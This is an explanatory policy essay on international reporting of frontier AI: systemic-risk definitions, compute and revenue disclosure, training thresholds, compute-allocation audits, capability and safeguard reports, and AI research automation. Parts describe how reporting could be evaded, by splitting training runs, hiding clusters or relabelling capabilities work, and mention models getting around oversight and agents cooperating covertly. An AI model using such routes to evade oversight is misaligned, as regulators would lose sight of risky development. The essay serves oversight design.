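# International reporting and systemic risk assessment for frontier AI development

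## Why governments want shared information about frontier AI

Proposals for international reporting on frontier AI would have its developers tell governments what they are building, and have governments share what they learn with each other. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including those not yet available outside the company that built them. Most governments have no frontier developer in their country, and they tend to learn about a new model at about the same time as its customers.

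Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The United States accounted for 59 notable models and China for 35. Outsiders know least about the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

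Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal values, called weights, until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both use computing power, or compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) or hours of chip use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Google DeepMind was close behind, followed by Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Together, the five had the equivalent of about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's figure for the world total. These numbers are rough (DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million). About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025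 went to research and training, and outsiders see very little of that half.

A developer can also use a model inside the company, sometimes long before customers get it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and limit the term to systems used only within the organisation that made them. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards. Some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and some have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites disclosures by Anthropic, whose staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI, whose researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Its definition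 of internal deployment includes any model used for privileged work such as AI research, even if customers can use it too. That definition seems better for a reporting rule, since a rule limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that the developer also uses to build its successor.

Outsiders can learn about a released model without its maker's cooperation, because users complain about it, researchers probe it, and competitors test it. They can't do this with an internal model. Kwon and Casper note that regulators therefore cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. Regulators have more insight into other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they test anything, whereas most legal duties for frontier AI begin at release.

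Voluntary access has not reliably given governments the information they want. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, would not get to test new models from either company. The American review process is also opaque. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described unpublished White House rules that mainly the big developers had read. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at the two companies doubt whether some unreleased models are safe to release. A government without its own testing access can use little besides press reports to judge whether those employees are right.

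### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Much of the debate is about "systemic risk", and people use the phrase in two ways.

Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model into the products other firms build on it.

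Nobody can directly measure whether a model has high-impact capabilities, so the EU AI Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission may accept or reject the argument, and it may also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties.

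The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations can still trigger a report, but it no longer singles out frontier models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments wanted one. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the old number. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and training runs get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would perform 10^25 operations in roughly four hours.

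The EU's AI Act has a gap too. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission does count internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. It is much less clear whether a model doing AI research inside a laboratory qualifies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the AI Act and California's equivalent law in mind, covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight.

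The older meaning of systemic risk comes from finance, where it concerns links between institutions. After the 2008 crash, the G20 asked for help in deciding which parts of the financial system were systemically important. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that begins with damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy. It considers an institution's size, whether others could do its job if it failed, and how closely it is connected to others. A clearing house, which settles trades between other firms, can matter even if it is small, because no other firm can replace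 it at short notice. A cluster of small banks can matter as much as one large bank if they all get into trouble together.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the AI Act narrowed the term "systemic risk" when it borrowed it. If hundreds of employers and lenders relied on the same ageing, mid-sized model and it turned out to have a serious bias, the failure would affect all of them at once. Yet the Act would probably not count it as systemic, because the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. They also note that a model can lose its systemic-risk status simply because a better one comes out, even though its use has not changed. They accept a compute threshold as a way of choosing which developers to regulate, but object to the Act treating that choice as a definition of where the danger lies.

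Below, "systemic risk" has the AI Act's meaning when the subject is a duty under the Act. Otherwise, it means the risk of large-scale harm that spreads across a society, a market or a border. The difference affects what a report has to contain. A developer can report what its model can do, but it knows much less about how many hospitals depend on that model and what they would do without it. An assessment in the finance sense needs that information.

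### What developers would report, and to whom

In international reporting, a developer reports to an authority in its own country, which passes some of the report to an international body. That body pools it with reports from elsewhere. Assessors, perhaps scientists like those who write the International AI Safety Report, judge what the pooled material means for risk, and governments decide whether to act on that judgement. Parts of the first step already exist in law. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The international steps are mostly still proposals.

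Four kinds of information would travel along the chain:

- **Investment and compute**: how much a developer is spending and how much computing power it has, which hint at how large its next model may be.
- **Capabilities**: what its models can do in tests, whether or not it has released them.
- **Safeguards**: what the developer does to keep a model under control, and how hard it has tried to defeat its own protections.
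- **Incidents**: what has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) develops an early version of the idea. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind. The scheme accounts for trade secrets by sorting information according to how much a competitor could gain from it.

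| Category | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, compute, training data, expected uses | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Alignment methods, protections against misuse, security standards, staff screening | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

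In cybersecurity, for example, only governments would learn which cloud providers and data centres a developer uses for training. If a model discovered a new kind of software vulnerability, other developers in the scheme would hear about it as well, but not how the company had built the model. Sharing between companies is reciprocal, so only developers that contribute information receive any. This gives hesitant companies a reason to join and prevents free-riding.

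Kolt and colleagues also set four conditions for a government that receives reports. It must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. They acknowledge that their categories overlap, since a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and a commercial advance. They don't settle whether a report is due a set number of days before release or when a system reaches some level of capability. The scheme covers compute but not spending. The government recipients they name are American and British, and the design includes no way to pass reports between countries. An international version would need every recipient to meet the same four conditions, which would be difficult for a large group of states.

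### Knowing in time to act

Kolt and colleagues wanted better-informed regulation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a more urgent reason for governments to track AI capabilities: they may one day want to stop or slow development, and by then it may be too late. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, but the argument does not depend on anyone wanting a halt today.

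Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and a government can find a facility that size. Running the finished model takes only a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, ordinary training leaves copies of them on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Restraint is therefore far easier before a catastrophically dangerous model exists than after. Barnett includes in that category models that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, so governments might need to act well before any model looks frightening in itself.

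There are no clear points of no return, and governments may recognise a threshold only after developers have crossed it. Barnett therefore wants governments to start monitoring now, at a minimum by requiring reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and by giving whistleblowers legal protection. Audits and resident inspectors could follow. Barnett also suggests that states exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on internal capabilities, partly to build trust for a later agreement and partly so that each side can tell how close the other is to something dangerous.

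The case for monitoring early seems right, but the case for moving from monitoring to restraint is weaker, partly for reasons in Barnett's own account. Benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk. Even with honest, complete reports, a government might not be able to tell when to act. Barnett's answer is to act conservatively, before the signals are clear. But if governments have to act without a clear signal, the most useful reports may be the routine ones about where the chips are and who owns them, because any restraint would depend on that information.

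A government also needs power over the developer. The EU can fine companies that want to sell there. Britain's position looks weaker, because if developers can decline to give its testing institute a model, as Kelly reported, the government would probably struggle to stop them from training the next one. Even a state with full authority over its own companies has to worry about companies in other countries. Barnett lists refusal of international verification and weak enforcement among the ways restraint could fail, but replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, and that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably be frightened enough to enforce a deal. The second argument depends on leaders in rival countries becoming frightened at about the same time. If only one side does, it will have no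 partner for an agreement, even if its information is good.

Reports could even intensify competition. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer publicly discloses a large shift of compute towards internal use, its competitors may feel pressure to speed up their own AI research. Governments could easily react the same way to pooled reports about a rival's progress. Charnock and colleagues would restrict such details to confidential reports to regulators. This would ease the pressure on competing companies, but would do little to ease it on competing states if regulators then shared the information.

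Governments can also use warnings for purposes other than restraint. A country with no frontier developer cannot stop a training run in California, but if it learned some weeks ahead that a coming model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, it could patch its own. Kolt and colleagues similarly imagine national security experts responding to a report of new cyber or biological capabilities by proposing further tests. Such uses are more modest than Barnett's and require much less agreement between states. They still require recipients who can understand the report, keep it secret and act on it, and Kolt and colleagues count the lack of such people among the main ways their scheme could fail.

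## Reporting investment and computing power

A developer has to raise money, order chips and find electricity long before it has a new model to test, so reports on these steps could reach a government earlier than any test result. They would also be less specific. A government that learns a company has doubled its stock of chips can expect a more capable model, but it won't know what the model will be good at.

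| What a developer could report | What a government could infer | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and signed contracts | Roughly how much compute the developer will have in a year or more | Whether research or customers will get it |
| Number and type of chips | The largest training run the developer could attempt | Whether it is attempting one |
| Data centres and electricity supply | Where the chips are, and when new ones can start work | What the chips are doing |
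| Planned training runs | When a stronger model may arrive | How good the training methods are |
| Split of compute between uses | How much effort goes into raising capabilities | What the research has found |

Compute has practical advantages over the alternatives because only a few companies have enough of it to train a frontier model, and outsiders can check some facts about it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, location and allocation of compute among what inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

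### Money

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion. In October, the reported figure was $50 billion, although the business had not shrunk. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) traced the difference to sales through partners such as cloud providers.

When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider kept $20, the same sale would add $100 to Anthropic's revenue or $80 to OpenAI's, with the same profit in either case. American accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.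 The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

The word "annualized" causes a second problem. A company that sells $4.2 billion of services in one month can multiply by twelve and report about $50 billion, regardless of its sales in the other eleven months. If an international body pooled such figures without common rules, OpenAI could look almost 30% smaller than it would under Anthropic's method. The method could also matter legally for smaller companies. California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the method might determine whether a company that sells mostly through cloud providers exceeds that threshold.

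Revenue is a weak guide to future models. Contracts for compute are a better one, and Anthropic had to describe its contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The accounts also contain a loss of about $80 billion, which is easy to misread. Mowshowitz attributes it to a rise in the value of Anthropic's stock, which forced the company to revalue notes it had issued. Cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

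The $800 billion is probably the most useful number for a government, since much of it must be for chips that Anthropic is not yet using. It is still a shaky forecast, because the commitments are about six times the cash on hand and Anthropic will have to pay for most of them out of future sales or new funding. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can leave at any time. If they did, the company might try to cut its orders. It might also give spare chips to its researchers, which would speed up AI development while revenue fell.

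Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, and the shares began trading two days later. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish regular financial reports, including annual audited accounts, and tell investors promptly about certain major events. It faces lawsuits and penalties if it misleads them, so these reports carry more legal weight than most of what AI companies publish. But securities law is meant to protect investors, and it has no general rule requiring a company to disclose the size of a training run or the share of its chips used for research. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus describes AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A government can learn the company's intentions from the prospectus, but would need a different kind of report to learn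 how many chips are used for this work. Privately held developers don't have to publish a prospectus or these regular reports.

Spending is harder still to compare between countries, because chip prices, wages and state subsidies differ. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) compares compute instead and estimates that the US has about nine times as much as China. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. If that happened, the gap between the two countries' largest projects would be much smaller. A table of national totals would therefore also need to show who controls the chips.

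### Chips, data centres and electricity

A chip register would list who owns each large batch of AI chips, where the chips are and who is using them. Location and user matter because developers rent much of their compute. An American company might use chips in a Gulf state that belong to a cloud provider from a third country, and all three governments could count them. A register has to settle in advance whether to count a chip under the country where it is located or the country of the company that controls it.

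Developers may also use several kinds of chip, such as Nvidia's GB200s and H100s alongside Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Reporting a single total requires converting them to a common unit, usually H100 equivalents. Even the figure for one chip can vary with numerical precision, since an H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for standards on what to count and how to report it. One of its hard cases is a pair of models built on the same base that differ only by a little extra training. A regulator who had examined one could learn almost nothing from examining the other, but the two will sometimes behave differently. For this reason, the paper suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or whole families of models.

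Electricity use provides a rough check on a chip count. Including its share of servers and cooling, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. A company can't easily conceal a power connection of that size, but the grid operator can't tell whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the conversion needs regular updating.

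To turn chips into an estimate of a training run, multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice (the utilisation) and by the length of the run in seconds. For 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second, 40% utilisation and 90 days:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 31 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, which such a cluster would pass in under three days. It would pass 10^26, the threshold in the US executive order of 2023, after 29 days. In 90 days, a developer could reach 10^26 with about 32,000 chips, or 10^25 with about 3,200. A government can therefore use a register to identify which companies are able to cross a threshold, but developers have to give notice of their runs for it to know which of them are doing so.

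### Thresholds and notice of training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Section 4.2(a) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require extensive reporting from developers. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry.

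Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the government. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights from theft and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

The order also required anyone with a networked cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and computing power. The cluster in the worked example, with 100,000 chips each performing 10^15 operations a second, exactly meets that threshold. This rule was arguably better suited to international purposes than the other half of the order, because a cluster exists before the training run begins and a more efficient algorithm does not reduce its capacity.

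In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No federal rule replaced the order's duty to report large computing clusters. California's legislature used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed. It used the threshold again in SB 53, which became law and carries penalties of up to $1 million.

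A notice could contain much more than a number of operations. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models at several stages, including before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) works out what they might share at those stages. Its list includes:

- the location and owner of each cluster, its main energy source and its total computing power;
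- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity precautions;
- the internal teams and outside bodies that will test the model, their resources, and how many weeks or months they will have.

The testing schedule may be the most valuable item to report. If a government learns in March that the testers will get ten days in June, it has time to object before testing begins. A report at release would come too late to change the schedule.

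### How developers divide their compute

If one company uses most of its chips to serve customers and another with identical chips uses most of them to build its next model, a government should expect a jump in capabilities only from the second. The split also shows what a company values. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that a developer which sells less inference than its customers would buy, to keep compute for research, must value that research above the lost revenue. The paper concludes that a regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would free compute for extra safety work by cutting research rather than by rationing customers further. It also notes that developers do not yet keep the accounts needed to audit the split.

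*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed plan for creating those accounts, which it calls "verified compute allocation disclosures". Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to start "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable AI. The disclosures would work in four steps.

The company records every job on its chips in a database and measures each job in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Each entry includes the chip type and the time. An entry for inference also includes the model, the amount of text it processed and a transcript, unless the company has agreed to keep no data for that user. For a research job, the company logs the code, the datasets, any AI agent that launched the job, and any further jobs that the job launched. Without records of what launched each job, an auditor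 could lose track of work that agents hand to one another.

The company counts its chips in a common unit, estimates how many sat idle, and uses AI and human reviewers to classify the work done on the rest. "Capabilities" work is anything that makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments on algorithms, data preparation, training, and internal inference that supports these. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define this category precisely, but they think this is tolerable as long as no work left out of it can speed up capabilities much.

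**Disclosure.** The company would regularly publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, chip conversion rates and estimated error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be selected. Dean and Larsen would first put this information in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move it into financial filings or another channel where false statements have serious consequences.

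An independent auditor checks the disclosure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is used as the company claims, and then establish that there is no other compute. Examining the log more closely won't help with the second task, because a hidden cluster would not appear in it. Lifland would like the results to be public but does not think they have to be, so a confidential version could go to governments.

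*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean's (2026) own copy of the plan, gives two versions of an example disclosure. In the first, a company is racing ahead, and in the second, it has moved compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
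| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | about 1% |

These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real company. Dean and Larsen add the small last row to capabilities, for totals of 66% and 20%. Otherwise, a company could serve customers, train on the results and report all of it as ordinary business.

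That is one of several ways to cheat. Dean and Larsen mark seven points of attack on their diagram of the process, five of them between the chips and the log. The other two, at the classification stage, particularly worry them because they can happen without an outright lie. In one, the company relies on compute outside its own accounts. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forerunner from August, gives the example of an outside firm that generates and grades training data and sends it back. In the other, the company classes capabilities work as something else. A team under pressure to show a low number may start describing borderline projects as safety research, and quite possibly believe it. Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. Executives could still lie, or staff could hide work from them, but a chief executive who has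 to make that statement has a reason to find out whether it is true.

An earlier proposal was meant to avoid disputes over which research counts as safety research. It would have required companies to devote perhaps 25% of their compute to safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of research they had to publish, which would make the safety work less useful. The proposed starting level was 5%, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities research.

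Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They do not specify in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of. Suppose a regulator caps capabilities work at 15% of compute. If the error is 6% of the reported share, a cheating company could reach 15.9%. If it is six percentage points of the company's total compute, the company could reach 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, six points would be about 100,000 H100s, as many chips as the whole cluster in the worked example. A government would need to settle which meaning applies before adopting the plan. The 6% is an estimate of what a stronger audit could achieve, and is separate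 from the error rate that each company would publish about itself.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. The disclosures would be useful regardless of that forecast. Even a government that didn't want to slow AI development would learn a lot from seeing a company's capabilities share rise from 40% to 64%.

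### Where compute misleads

Compute is a proxy for capability that becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, reproducing the model in the worked example would take less than 10^26 operations after two years and less than 10^25 after five. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it once covered. Governments can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but the reporting requirement would then extend to smaller companies and eventually universities.

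Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways a developer can get a capable model without a large training run of its own. It can fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further for a new purpose), distill a stronger model by training a new one on its outputs, or expand a trained model by adding to it. In each case, much of the relevant compute went into an earlier model, perhaps at another company. SB 53 partly addresses this by including later fine-tuning and modification in a model's total compute. Distillation from a competitor's model is harder to count, since the developer may not know how much compute that model took.

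A developer can also make a finished model perform better by letting it work on a problem for longer or by running many copies at once. This computation, called inference, doesn't add to the training count. The distinction between training and inference is blurry even during training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, and making the attempts is inference. Dean and Larsen classify those attempts as internal inference and count them as capabilities work. A rule that counted only the operations that adjust a model's weights would miss them.

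*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. This would address many of these problems. A company that must report because of its size gains nothing by keeping each model just under a threshold, and its experiments, fine-tuning and internal inference all belong in the same report. The approach also partly addresses algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Lifland warns that a rule which only delayed training runs would let better methods accumulate unused, so the eventual run could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Company-wide reports might warn a government of this by showing that the company was spending far more on experiments, which the size of its last run would not reveal. However, a rule based on size can overlook a small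 company with a very good idea or a very good model to copy.

A developer that rents chips could avoid reporting a large run by splitting it across several accounts or cloud providers so that no single piece looked reportable, much as people split up bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine the forms this could take and design a detection method using information that cloud providers could realistically have. Cloud providers could also report their largest customers, so that a regulator could compare what the provider and the developer report about each contract.

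None of this helps much if the chips belong to the developer, or to a state that is hiding them. Today's fleets are so large that leaving out a small share of the chips could hide a major training run. The 32,000 chips that could reach 10^26 operations in 90 days are less than 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A hidden cluster of that size would be unlikely to overtake a frontier developer using the other 98%, which is reassuring if the worry is a race between companies. It is much less reassuring if 32,000 chips are enough to build something dangerous, and better algorithms make that more likely every year.

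## Reporting capabilities and safeguards

A government cannot learn what a new model can do from the number of chips its developer owns. Someone has to test the model, and before release often only the developer has access to it. A capability report would give governments the test results in enough detail for their own experts to judge them. Developers publish similar information in the "system cards" that accompany new models, and those that signed the EU's Code of Practice also send the Commission a report on each model the code covers.

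The report would begin with dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or helping somebody work with a pathogen. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, noted in August 2026 that current models can design working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. The report would then cover autonomy, meaning how long and complicated a job the model can finish without help. Automated AI research, in which AI systems work to improve AI systems, is the kind of autonomy governments know least about.

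Scores like these are hard to interpret without the test conditions. Suppose a developer tests the version of a model that customers will get, and it completes 5% of a set of weapons tasks because it refuses the rest. A helpful-only version might complete 70%. The 5% measures how well the refusals work against an ordinary user, while the 70% is closer to what a thief could get from stolen weights after training the refusals away. A government needs both numbers. It also needs to know which tools the testers gave the model, how much time and compute they had, and whether the developer kept training the model after the tests.

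The report would also cover safeguards, including training a model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer largely on their own) and security for the model's weights. A list of safeguards is of little use without details of how hard people tried to get past each one, how long it took them, and what the developer changed afterwards.

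The directors of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote on 29 November that current safeguard techniques have "significant limitations" (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They added that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October and attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities. If METR is right, a report that shows a jump in capabilities should also make a government less confident in the safeguards, even if the developer has not changed them.

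Governments would also have to agree on testing methods. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI published trends from two years of its own tests. In August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House had kept its evaluation framework unpublished. If the United States shared its scores without the framework, recipients could not tell whether a difference between American and British scores came from the models or only from the tests.

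### Time horizons

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models generally fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%.

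If h is the horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is roughly:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of k. If k is 1, for simplicity, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours, 90% of three-hour tasks, and 99% of tasks that take about 16 minutes. A hospital that wants to delegate work to the model would care about the 99% figure, while an attacker who can try again after each failure may accept a success rate well below 50%.

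The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs. A model might finish a 27-hour task in one hour, or run for a week and make no progress.

On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. As recently as August, IFP was using a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. A government that extended the August trend would expect a horizon of about 90 hours by November 2027, while METR's newer rate gives about 270. Neither is a safe forecast, but the gap shows how quickly an official estimate can go out of date.

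AISI similarly measures hacking ability by the length of cyber task that AI can complete alone. That length was at first doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Two institutions using different tasks have therefore both found that the trend is speeding up. Together their findings are better evidence than either alone, though both institutions used tasks whose answers a computer can often check.

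A time horizon would make a convenient reporting threshold. A minister can understand "a week of skilled work" much more easily than 10^26 operations, and a developer can't use a more efficient algorithm to get under the threshold. But the rule would have to specify the tasks, the success rate and the tools. Otherwise, a developer near the threshold could choose harder tasks and report a shorter horizon. METR also finds that models are improving on work that is hard to score, where a single number in hours is much less reliable.

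### How much AI research AI is doing

AISI's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, describes the current state of AI research inside the companies. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation". If the process no longer needed people, it would be recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. AISI is uncertain how far or how fast automation will go, and says progress could slow as well as speed up.

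Governments need to measure how much AI is used to automate AI research because this affects how long their other measurements stay valid. AISI warns that faster research could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards. This automation is also very hard to observe from outside, since tests of a released model do not show how many copies of it worked on its successor, what they did, or how closely anyone supervised them.

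The letter to Burnham includes some of the most specific figures so far. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary, relays three of them.

| Source of the figure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Half an eight-hour day of agent work for each day a researcher works | Nearly six eight-hour days | Amount of work |
| Anthropic | AI leads under 1% of research and development | AI leads 26%, with people supervising | Share of work |
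| METR | Not given | Models improve about twice as fast as before | Speed of progress |

OpenAI's figure has risen about twelvefold in under a year, and its agents complete nearly half of these multi-hour research tasks without human help. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model to get that rating. But OpenAI defines this category itself, and another company could give a model that does the same work a different label.

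The figures in the table can't be converted into each other. Suppose AI did 26% of a company's research instantly while people did the other 74% at their old pace, with all the work done in sequence. Research would take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is about 2. Both figures can be right because people also use AI in the work they lead, but a government could not have calculated the speed from the share. The share is also ambiguous, since 26% of tasks, 26% of staff hours and 26% of computing power would be very different amounts of automation. An international report would have to choose one definition and require every developer to use it.

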